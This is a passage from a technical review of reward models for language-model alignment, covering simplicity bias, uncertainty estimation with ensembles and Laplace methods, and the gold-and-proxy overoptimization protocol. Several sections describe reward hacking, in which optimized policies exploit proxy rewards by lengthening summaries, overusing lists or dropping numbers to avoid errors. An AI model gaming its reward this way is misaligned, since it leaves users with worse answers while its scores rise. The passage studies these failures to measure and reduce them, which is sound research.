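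In the Gaussian-process limit, a network no longer learns features. *Beyond NNGP* (2026) explains that the features become fixed and independent of the data, so learning reduces to regression with a predetermined kernel. Ordinary GPs showed this weakness in Binary world. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (2025) cites proofs that finite networks outperform GPs in several shallow settings.

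A network's kernel can adapt to the data even at infinite width. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) derives limits, other than the GP limit, in which it does. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes another approach, which starts from the GP as a case that theorists can solve and then adds the effects of finite width.

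### The objection that every prior favours simplicity

Sterkenburg discusses the work of Mingard and colleagues and doubts that the comparison with the universal prior explains much. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code in which more probable hypotheses have shorter descriptions. A hypothesis with a probability of 1/1,024, for example, gets a ten-bit description. The designer who gave "confident tone" a high prior weight was effectively using a language with a short word for it. Every prior therefore favours simplicity in some language, so saying that a prior favours simplicity is informative only if the language is specified.

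The small networks prefer functions that are simple in a language close to Lempel–Ziv compression. Sterkenburg considers this finding interesting and possibly significant, but objects to calling it a proxy for the universal prior. The universal prior is reliable because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. The proof of reliability would hold for any other positive weights, so it doesn't depend on favoring simple hypotheses. A real network might share the universal prior's preference for simplicity, but because the network is computable, it can't give weight to every computable hypothesis.

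The choice of language also includes how the inputs are ordered and encoded. Mingard and colleagues compress each function's outputs in a fixed order. Shuffling the 128 inputs could turn a regular string into one that looks random, although the function would be the same. A network's preference similarly depends on the encoding, because a rule that needs one input variable under one encoding may need a combination of several under another.

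Another problem is that these results concern networks with random weights or the smallest possible weights, and a reward model has neither. It starts from pretrained weights, which determine the functions it can easily learn. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the success of large language models comes from preferences other than the simplicity preference that networks have before training.

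Part of the objection has a good answer, because the claim about networks specifies how fast probability falls with complexity, and the version with a weaker preference for simple functions generalized worse. The researchers also report similar results with other complexity measures. These findings support the preference as an explanation of why networks generalize, but not as a substitute for the universal prior. An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), left open whether the connection to the universal prior is superficial or profound.

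Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) offer a more ambitious reply in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They agree that simplicity has no absolute meaning, and propose measuring it relative to the information a learner already has. *Hamlet* is long, but someone with internet access can retrieve it with a one-line command, so it is simple for that person. A learner's existing information can include the weights of a pretrained model.

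They then consider a universal mixture that can consult this information. They prove that, up to a constant, its total log loss exceeds that of any rival predictor by at most the amount of additional information about the data that the rival's code contains. A rival can therefore have a much lower loss only if someone has, in effect, built some of the answers into it.

This gives a principled way to choose the language, but it doesn't make the mixture computable. Ebtekar and colleagues also say that nobody has yet shown whether the preferences of real networks extend to all short programs. In reward learning, the bound covers only the prediction of judgements as they arrive, including annotators' mistakes, and not the true reward of responses that an optimizer finds later and nobody judges. Sterkenburg's objection therefore seems right about the strong claim. A network's preference for simplicity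 is a prior that researchers can measure, but it is one particular prior, and it may or may not suit human preferences.

### "Longer is better" and "answers the question"

Suppose people compare two answers to the same question. We describe each answer with three variables, each coded as +1 or −1: the question's topic (q), the answer's topic (a) and whether the answer is long (l). In every training pair, the preferred answer is long and on topic, and the other is short and off topic. The rules "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the answer that is on topic" fit these comparisons equally well.

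For a network that receives q, a and l, the length rule is simpler because it depends on one input. The relevance rule depends on whether q and a match, which can't be determined from either one alone. The kernel of the very wide ReLU network assigns 16.7% of the reward's prior variance to the part that depends only on length and 4.1% to the part that depends only on the match.

The comparisons fix only the sum of the two effects. If both topics are equally common, the most probable reward function divides the credit in proportion to the prior variances, so length gets 80 percent and relevance gets 20 percent. More comparisons of the same kind will not change this split. If the preferred answers lead by 2 in reward and the optimizer produces a long, off-topic answer and a short, on-topic one, the long answer leads by 1.2, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose it 77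 percent of the time.

A different encoding does change the model's prediction. Suppose we replace the answer's topic with an input that records whether the topics match. This loses no information, since we can still work out the answer's topic from the other inputs. Each rule now depends on one input, so the credit splits evenly between the rules and the model predicts even odds for the new pair.

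Pretraining changes the encoding much more. If an engineer trains only the head of a pretrained model, and relevance and length correspond to separate directions in its features, each gets credit in proportion to the square of how much it changes the features. If relevance changes them three times as much as length does, relevance gets 90 percent of the credit. So "simple" here means prominent in the pretrained features, regardless of the length of the shortest program. A language model probably represents whether an answer fits its question, but it also represents length, and their relative prominence needs to be measured.

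Real data usually contain some pairs in which the two rules disagree. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, provide a way to estimate how many comparisons a learner needs before it gives up the simpler rule. They treat the learner as choosing the rule with the smallest total cost:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits to encode one judgement given the rule

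where N is the number of judgements. A more accurate rule saves some bits on every judgement, so it eventually repays a longer description.

Suppose people pick the on-topic answer 90 percent of the time, and the on-topic answer is also the longer one in 90 percent of pairs. The length rule then predicts their choices with 82 percent accuracy, and the relevance rule encodes each choice in 0.21 fewer bits on average. If the relevance rule itself takes 200 more bits to describe, it gives the shorter total description after about 950 comparisons. If the on-topic answer is longer in 99 percent of pairs, this takes about 8,000 comparisons, and if it is always longer, the relevance rule never catches up. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the descriptions of complex rules. If it cut the extra 200 bits to 20, 95 comparisons would be enough in the first case.

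The researchers tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, and the digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. They estimated the complexity of each rule from how quickly a network learned it in isolation, then predicted how much data a network would need before it switched from colour to shape. Across all their tests, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually.

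More data did not always help. In another version, each image contained a small watermark that predicted the label better than the digit's shape, but the networks had to memorize many patterns to use it. They relied on shape with moderate amounts of data but switched to the watermarks with more, which would fail on images from elsewhere. A reward model might similarly learn the quirks of one group of annotators once it has enough of their judgements, though this is an extrapolation, because Marty and colleagues trained image classifiers from random weights.

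### What is known about reward models

Researchers have found by measurement that reward models often score longer answers and lists too highly and retain values from pretraining, but they have not shown that a preference for simple functions is the cause. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that length gets too much weight because a single score can represent it more easily than conciseness, but does not measure how much more easily. Fein and colleagues cite work that explains length bias partly by how much information an answer contains, which people may want.

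The available evidence shows that preference data contain simple rules to learn. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for surface features in RewardBench 2, the newer benchmark for reward models. In its Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest features were not words, and length and formatting were mostly signs of a rejected answer. A model that had learned "longer is better" would do badly there. Headings were informative in the subset on factual accuracy, but none of 95 candidate features was significant in the subset on precise instructions. The search did not involve a reward model, so it shows which shortcuts exist in the data, not which ones a model would take.

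Evidence about which shortcuts networks learn comes mainly from image classifiers. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained three types of network on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The networks had a consistent order of preference, and on photographs of faces they relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares such preferences to the way speakers shorten words, which depends on their anatomy and the language they already know. A network's preferences similarly depend on its architecture and training data, so the order found in image networks may not carry over to a pretrained language model.

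An engineer can test this directly, for example by applying the method of Marty and colleagues to a reward model. The engineer would build comparisons in which length and relevance agree in a known share of pairs, then record when the model switches from one to the other. Repeating the test with several starting models would show how much easier pretraining makes the relevance rule to learn. The test should also vary formatting and tone, because a model that stops using length may switch to one of those instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* finds that reward models rely on several correlated features at once.

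A check that takes less work follows from *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, which argues that when a problem is hard, an easy solution is probably a shortcut. Its method trains a deliberately small network to detect shortcuts in a dataset. For preference data, the small model could be given only surface counts, such as the number of words and headings. If it predicts most of the judgements, those comparisons provide little evidence that a larger model has learned anything about accuracy or relevance. The most informative pairs are then the ones the small model gets wrong.

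## Attaching uncertainty to a deep reward model

A standard deep reward model gives each response a single score, with no measure of how firmly the comparisons determined it. In the earlier example, the preferred answer was always both longer and on topic, and a long, off-topic answer scored 1.2 higher than a short, on-topic one. If the prior variances were 4 for the effect of length and 1 for the effect of relevance, this difference would have a posterior standard deviation of 1.8, because the comparisons fix only the sum of the two effects. Accounting for this uncertainty lowers the predicted chance that people choose the long answer from 77 to about 69 percent.

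Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as informative comparisons arrive, but the noise in people's judgements doesn't shrink. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network with billions of weights, so practical methods let one part of the model vary and treat the rest as known. If the part treated as known is wrong, the uncertainty estimate won't reflect that error.

### Which part of the model can vary

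The most common method is an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in some random choice such as their starting weights. The mean of their scores serves as the reward, and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods from ETH Zurich, includes an ensemble of 20 small networks, or heads, on top of one language model. This adds little compute because the language model processes each response only once. But all the heads receive the same features, so if a true summary and an invented one have identical features, the ensemble shows no uncertainty about which is better.

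An adapter is the set of weights that low-rank adaptation adds to a language model, so the features can also vary across an ensemble of adapters. *RewardUQ* uses eight adapters, each of which must process every response separately. An engineer can also fine-tune several whole models from the same starting point, which takes more compute, or pretrain each member separately, which takes even more.

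The Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. As in Chu and Ghahramani's method for Gaussian processes, it finds the most probable weights and fits a normal distribution around them. If only the weights of a linear head can vary, the standard deviation of a response's reward is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = λI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

Here z lists the response's features, 1/λ is the prior variance of each weight, and I is the identity matrix. For comparison i, dᵢ is the difference between the two responses' features, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of the choice. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the data contain 100 comparisons with nearly even odds, each between responses that differ by one unit in feature 1 and have the same value of feature 2. The standard deviation of the weight on feature 1 falls from 1 to 0.20, while that of the weight on feature 2 stays at 1. The predicted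 reward is therefore highly uncertain for a response with an unusually high value of feature 2.

*RewardUQ* leaves out the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which saves computation when new comparisons keep arriving. Since that factor is at most 1/4, each comparison then counts at least four times as much as it should. In the example, the standard deviation for feature 1 would be 0.10 instead of 0.20.

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the Laplace approximation to adapter weights. The uncertainty in a response's score then depends on how much small changes to the adapter would change that score. This method accounts for uncertainty in more of the network than a linear head does, but it considers only reward functions close to the trained one, whereas the members of an ensemble can be far apart.

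| Method | What can vary | What the method treats as known | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | Small networks on top | The language model's features | Very little |
| Ensemble of adapters | Small additions to the layers | The pretrained weights | One pass per member for each response |
| Ensemble of fine-tuned models | All weights, from one starting point | The starting point | Several full models |
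| Ensemble with separate pretraining | All weights and the starting point | The architecture and the sources of data | Pretraining every member |
| Laplace on the last layer | The weights of the head | The language model's features | One matrix |
| Laplace on adapters | Adapter weights near the trained ones | The pretrained weights | Gradients for each response |
| Mean-and-variance head | The reward itself, as random noise | All weights | Almost nothing |

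### Why a variance head measures something else

A mean-and-variance head outputs a mean and a variance for each response, and models the response's reward as varying randomly around that mean. Training fits the variance to disagreement in the data. If half of all readers like jokes in an answer and half dislike them, the variance stays high no matter how many comparisons the engineer collects. For a response unlike any in the data, the network extrapolates both the mean and the variance, so the variance could be high or low.

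Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, use a related design that places a distribution on the preference probability itself. Their reward model reads N example comparisons along with the pair it has to judge, and its head returns a score and a confidence value for each response. Together these define a Beta distribution with mean μ and concentration τ, where a higher τ means a narrower distribution. A penalty of strength λ/N pulls the distribution towards the uniform one. Hong and colleagues proved that the loss for a pair is lowest at

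τ = 2 + N/λ and μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

With λ = 1, the best value of μ is 0.67 for one example and 0.94 for sixteen. This finite optimum is an improvement on the ordinary loss, under which the lead of the chosen response would grow without limit. More examples also raised the model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, from 60.5 to 70.8 percent. But the best concentration is the same for every pair with the same number of examples, so the loss does not train the model to be less confident about unfamiliar pairs.

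*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a head to predict quantiles of the reward, then sets the width of the interval around each prediction so that the intervals cover a chosen share of held-out rewards. It uses these widths as noise variances in reinforcement learning. This kind of calibration works as long as new responses resemble the held-out ones, which becomes less likely as the optimizer changes the policy.

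### The arbitrary zero point

Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so two ensemble members can make identical predictions about every pair of responses even if one scores every response ten points higher. The standard deviation of their scores is then about 7, entirely because of this constant offset. Taking the lowest score for each response doesn't help, because it always comes from the same member.

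In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) add a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero, and *RewardUQ* does the same for its ensembles. This penalty has the same purpose as the fixed reference point in Bıyık and colleagues' kernel. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that uncertainty about single rewards is ill-defined under the Bradley–Terry model, because even unlimited data would leave a free constant for each prompt. Their model takes both responses as input and predicts the difference in reward, which has no free constant.

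### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ* compares four methods: ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, a Laplace approximation on a linear head, and dropout. Dropout scores each response 20 times, randomly switching off some of the response's features each time. *RewardUQ* starts from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which their developers had already trained on about 26 million comparisons. It trains each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tests it on RewardBench.

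Each method produces an interval for every reward. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The study's ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

score = CT / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2W)

W is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, CT is the share that it ranks correctly with confidence, and CF is the share that it ranks wrongly with confidence. If W is 0.8, a model that is confident about every pair scores 0.40. With the same W, a model that is confident and correct on 60% of all pairs, and confident and wrong on 5%, scores 0.58.

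The study also measures calibration in two ways. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted preference probabilities and observed frequencies. If the model predicts 90 percent for a group of pairs and the observed frequency is 80 percent, the gap for that group is 0.10. The second measure uses the upper and lower bounds on each predicted probability and penalizes them only when the observed frequency falls outside them. Bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would score perfectly, so the ranking score is also needed.

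Model size and the choice of starting model had the largest effects, and no method was best in every setting. The Laplace head had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on one of the three training datasets. The two methods with fixed features did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than from an ordinary Qwen3 model. With Qwen3, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the features. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank with size because larger models were also more overconfident.

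Calibration was similar across methods, with an expected calibration error usually below 0.10. However, the ensemble of heads had sharply more errors on its bounds when it used the largest Qwen3 model.

These results suggest choosing the starting model before the uncertainty method. An engineer with a good reward model can add a Laplace head with little extra computation, while one with only a general language model should use a method that lets the features change during training. But a method with fixed features treats everything the starting model learned from its 26 million comparisons as certain, including any mistakes. *RewardUQ* also tests only on a fixed benchmark, not on responses that an optimizer has selected.

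### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether it helps to let the pretrained weights vary. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they were trained on. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models of each size.

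The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 new responses, they ranked different ones highest more than half the time. The responses that one model ranked highest also got lower scores from models with other pretraining seeds than from models that shared its seed.

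The researchers then built ensembles of five. In one test, the largest reward models, alone or in ensembles, picked the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, and a still larger reward model compared the picks with ordinary outputs of the summarizer. The picks won 85.3 percent of the time for the average single model, 87.3 percent for ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and 90 percent for ensembles that differed in their pretraining seeds. Because the larger model was trained on the same preference data and might share the ensembles' errors, the researchers also used PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data. It again rated the single models' picks significantly worse than the ensembles' picks. For a chat assistant, though, its ratings did not differ significantly between the two types of ensemble.

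How the ensemble combined its members' scores mattered less. The plain mean was usually best or close to it, and taking the lowest score did worse than the alternatives. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean helped slightly for the smaller models on the summary task.

The ensembles did not remove errors that all their members shared. Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a chat assistant on the mean score of an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds. The share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length. On a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

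The ensemble members agreed in these cases because they extrapolated in the same way to responses unlike the training data. Changing the pretraining seed leaves the architecture, the source of the text and the comparisons the same. Christian and colleagues found that Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models inherit different values, which suggests that mixing model families would add more variety. Public models make this practical, but mixing families would still not correct errors in the labels.

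### What averaging can't remove

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the error that members share from the error that makes them disagree. Suppose there are J members whose errors have mean zero, variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the mean's error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. With five members and σ² = 1, uncorrelated errors give the mean an error variance of 0.20 and produce a disagreement of 0.80. If the correlation is 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.92 and the disagreement falls to 0.08. An engineer who relied on disagreement would therefore trust the ensemble most when its mean was least reliable.

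By the same formula, an ensemble of J members is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If all the errors had equal variance, this would imply a correlation of about 0.56, and even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model, and any noise in that model looks like an error that all the members share.

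More analysis of the scores can't reveal an error that every ensemble member shares. Suppose every member gives lists one extra point. The scores are the same whether lists really are one point better or every member is wrong by one point. Afrin and Shihab proved the general result that telling two such cases apart takes outside evidence about quality or an extra assumption.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a matching conclusion about the optimized policy. They treat the members as independent draws from a distribution of reward models, such as repeated training runs. As the number of members n grows, the true reward of a policy optimized against their mean approaches that of a policy optimized against the average of the whole distribution. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many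 members. The policy approaches the best achievable one if that average equals the true reward, but if the training runs share a bias, it approaches the policy that is best for the biased reward.

Even for unbiased members, the worst-case guarantee is weak when optimization is strong. The bound includes a constant that can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With M = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 5 billion. The theorem shows why ensembles help and what they converge to, but it can't be used to determine how many members are enough in practice.

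Shared error among an ensemble's members is a form of misspecification, like the missing accuracy hypothesis in the summary example. The ensemble shows little uncertainty about an alternative that none of its members represents.

### Three ways to use the uncertainty

Reinforcement learning for language models usually maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. The best policy for a known reward r is

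π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

A small β acts like a low temperature and allows the policy to move far from its starting point. Ramachandran and Amir's result about the posterior mean also applies to this objective because the average reward is linear in r. The posterior variance therefore has no effect under this rule, which is called the neutral rule.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive an optimistic and a pessimistic alternative. Each replaces the uncertain reward with a single number:

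optimistic reward = β log E[exp(r/β)]

pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

If the posterior is normal with mean μ and variance σ², these become μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β). For example, if a response has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and β is 0.1, the variance is 0.25 and the adjustment is 0.25/0.2 = 1.25. The response is then worth 2.25 under the optimistic rule, 1 under the neutral rule and −0.25 under the pessimistic rule.

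These differences strongly affect the policy. Suppose another response has a reward of exactly 1, and the starting policy produces both equally often. The neutral rule keeps them equally likely. The optimistic rule makes the uncertain response about 270,000 times as likely as the certain one, and the pessimistic rule does the reverse.

The risk-neutral rule is right if the posterior is trustworthy and the goal is to maximize expected reward minus the KL penalty.

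The optimistic rule comes from treating the choice of a response as an inference problem. It takes the probability that a response is "optimal" to be proportional to exp(r/β), averages this over the possible rewards and then conditions on the response being optimal. But conditioning also changes the beliefs about the reward. In the example, it raises the expected reward of the uncertain response from 1 to 3.5 without any new evidence about it, which makes the rule a poor basis for choosing what to show users. Optimism makes more sense during data collection, when people will judge the response and a bad one does little harm. *RewardUQ* cites several methods that give uncertain responses a bonus for this purpose.

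For the pessimistic rule, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who can replace the posterior with a worse one, but incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the two. In the example, the adversary lowers the mean from 1 to −1.5, and adding the penalty of 1.25 gives −0.25. This rule suits an engineer who suspects the posterior is wrong and for whom a bad response is much worse than a missed good one. Optimizers also tend to select responses whose rewards are overestimated, which is another reason for caution. The drawback is that the policy avoids good responses merely because they are unfamiliar.

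The size of the penalty is a separate choice, set by the adversary's β. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the policy, but they say this is for simplicity and the two need not match. The pessimistic reward approaches the ensemble's mean score as the adversary's β grows, and its lowest score as β shrinks. The mean and the minimum are both common ways to combine scores. Another is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, a formula for the pessimistic reward that is exact if the posterior is normal.

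The normal formula can be very inaccurate when ensemble members disagree sharply. Suppose eight members give a response a reward of 1 and two give it −1, so the mean is 0.6 and the estimated variance is 0.71. With β at 0.1, the exact pessimistic reward is −0.84, but the normal formula gives −2.96, far below any member's score. The variance estimate also has a typical relative error of about 71 percent in an ensemble of five. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula as the default, because other features of the distribution are even harder to estimate from so few scores.

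Pessimism doesn't correct shared error, because its penalty comes from the same posterior that the engineer distrusts. If all the ensemble members score lists one point too high, the variance is zero and all three rules give the same inflated reward.

### Gains in best-of-n sampling

Yang and colleagues tested pessimism using a Laplace approximation on adapters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, served as the ground truth and labeled the training data for a small reward model with 70 million parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, the researchers sampled 12,500 responses from a language model and used the small reward model to pick the best of n. By their formula for the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, the largest n of 12,500 corresponds to about 8.4 nats.

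Without a penalty, the true reward of the selected responses started to fall once n was large enough. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from each score gave considerably better results. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance was perhaps slightly better. The penalty also grew with n, as expected if a larger n leads to selecting responses farther from the training data. An ordinary ensemble without a Laplace penalty also did much better than a single model.

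This setup favoured the method. The labels came from the same model that served as the ground truth, so annotators' biases could not affect them, and the small model's errors came mainly from its size and limited data.

The researchers also applied the penalty to ensembles. Their formula treats the members' errors as independent and divides the average variance by the number of members. Five identical models would therefore get a fifth of one model's variance, although the extra four add no information. The formula also leaves out disagreement between the members' mean scores.

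Afrin and Shihab compared several ways to combine the scores of five reward models when choosing among 32 language-model answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The full ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models on average, but neither an uncertainty penalty nor any other rule clearly beat the plain mean. The test was too small to rule out modest differences, because only about 3 percent of the language model's answers were correct.

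### Checking whether uncertainty rises with error

An uncertainty estimate is useful to an optimizer only if it is higher where the reward model is more often wrong. Xu and colleagues checked whether this holds for a model that puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a language model's features. They constrained the network's layers so that distances between features reflect differences between inputs, which makes the uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. A linear Laplace head lacks this property because its uncertainty is zero for any response whose features are all zero, however unfamiliar the response is.

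The model was more uncertain on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, than on its training dataset. When the researchers sorted the benchmark pairs into ten groups by uncertainty, accuracy tended to fall as uncertainty rose. They then sent the most uncertain pairs to a stronger but slower language model for a second judgement. This improved accuracy more than sending the same number of random pairs, so the uncertain pairs contained more errors that the second model could correct.

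Other evidence is less encouraging. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, and that using that uncertainty to choose new comparisons did no better than choosing at random.

The check should use responses from the optimized policy, because agreement on a benchmark doesn't guarantee agreement on those responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes such a test. The reward was a language model's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated it on answers from four other models and then left it unchanged. During reinforcement learning, they compared it with an answer key on 25,600 of the policy's own answers per run. The average reward never exceeded the true accuracy, and the gap between them did not grow. This shows good calibration on average for questions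 with known answers, but a reward can be right on average while being too high for some answers and too low for others.

To run the check on a reward model for open-ended responses, an engineer can sample pairs of responses from the policy before, during and after optimization and collect new human judgements of them. The pairs with the lowest uncertainty deserve the closest examination. If the model predicts a 95 percent preference for these pairs and people agree only 70 percent of the time, increasing the uncertainty penalty will do little, because these errors occur where the penalty is smallest.

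Reward models are a risky substitute for human judgements. Afrin and Shihab proved that two outside measures of quality can reveal the size of the error shared by an ensemble's members if the measures' own errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. But when they compared two reward models from different families, both kept out of the ensembles, the rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

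## Measuring what happens when the reward model is optimized

When a language model is optimized against a reward model, a rise in the reward model's score doesn't establish that the responses are getting better. Checking this requires judging the responses by another standard at many points during the optimization. The differences between neighbouring points are small, so people would have to make a large number of judgements at each one. Most researchers therefore use a second, larger reward model instead.

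### The gold-and-proxy protocol

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out the procedure that later studies follow:

1. Choose a large reward model and treat its score, the gold reward, as the truth.
2. Sample pairs of responses from a language model, and label the one with the higher gold reward as preferred.
3. Train smaller reward models, the proxies, on these comparisons.
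4. Optimize the language model's responses against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling.
5. At each level of optimization, score the responses with both models and plot the two averages against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold model, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons, and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth for testing. Because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, they shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero. They also rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

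As optimization increased, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. This pattern, called overoptimization, is clear only in averages over many prompts. For example, one prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer that a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, the top answer described a tornado, which raised the proxy reward from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward to −0.34. With n = 30,000, the top answer described a pothole, and the gold reward rose to 0.55.

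### Two formulas for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold reward is

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it accurately predicted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

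For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, where it equals α²/(4β) = 1.25. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, the peak comes at about n = 1,400.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
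| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

Ten samples give 72 percent of the largest possible gain, and a hundred give 94 percent. After the peak, the gold reward falls slowly because each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. At n = 60,000, it is only 7 percent below its peak.

Reinforcement learning can go much further, since each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. In its formula, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a value of βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is 1.36 at 7.4 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to 20 nats, so a modest improvement in the proxy allows much more optimization before the gold reward starts to fall.

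KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence, both to reach the peak gold reward and to go past it. A policy can also change in ways that affect neither reward but still increase the KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

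### What moves the peak

Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with the number of parameters, so the researchers could predict the peak gold reward for a given proxy size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, and only β changed.

The amount of data had a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same data did not help. The held-out loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after a single pass through 8,000. (Guessing gives 0.693.)

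Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy more. It started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. They tested only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

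In the most surprising result, the KL penalty, the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but left the gold reward unchanged. Its effect on the gold reward was like that of ending training sooner. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be especially sensitive to the training settings, so it isn't a strong reason to drop the penalty.

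Engineers can also pause optimization, collect comparisons of the policy's current responses and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of doing this, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds then adds βd log k to the gold reward. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, the gold reward is 1.23 with one round, 2.61 with two and 3.42 with three. They did not test these assumptions, and the formula must fail when the rounds become very short.

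### How much more data would help

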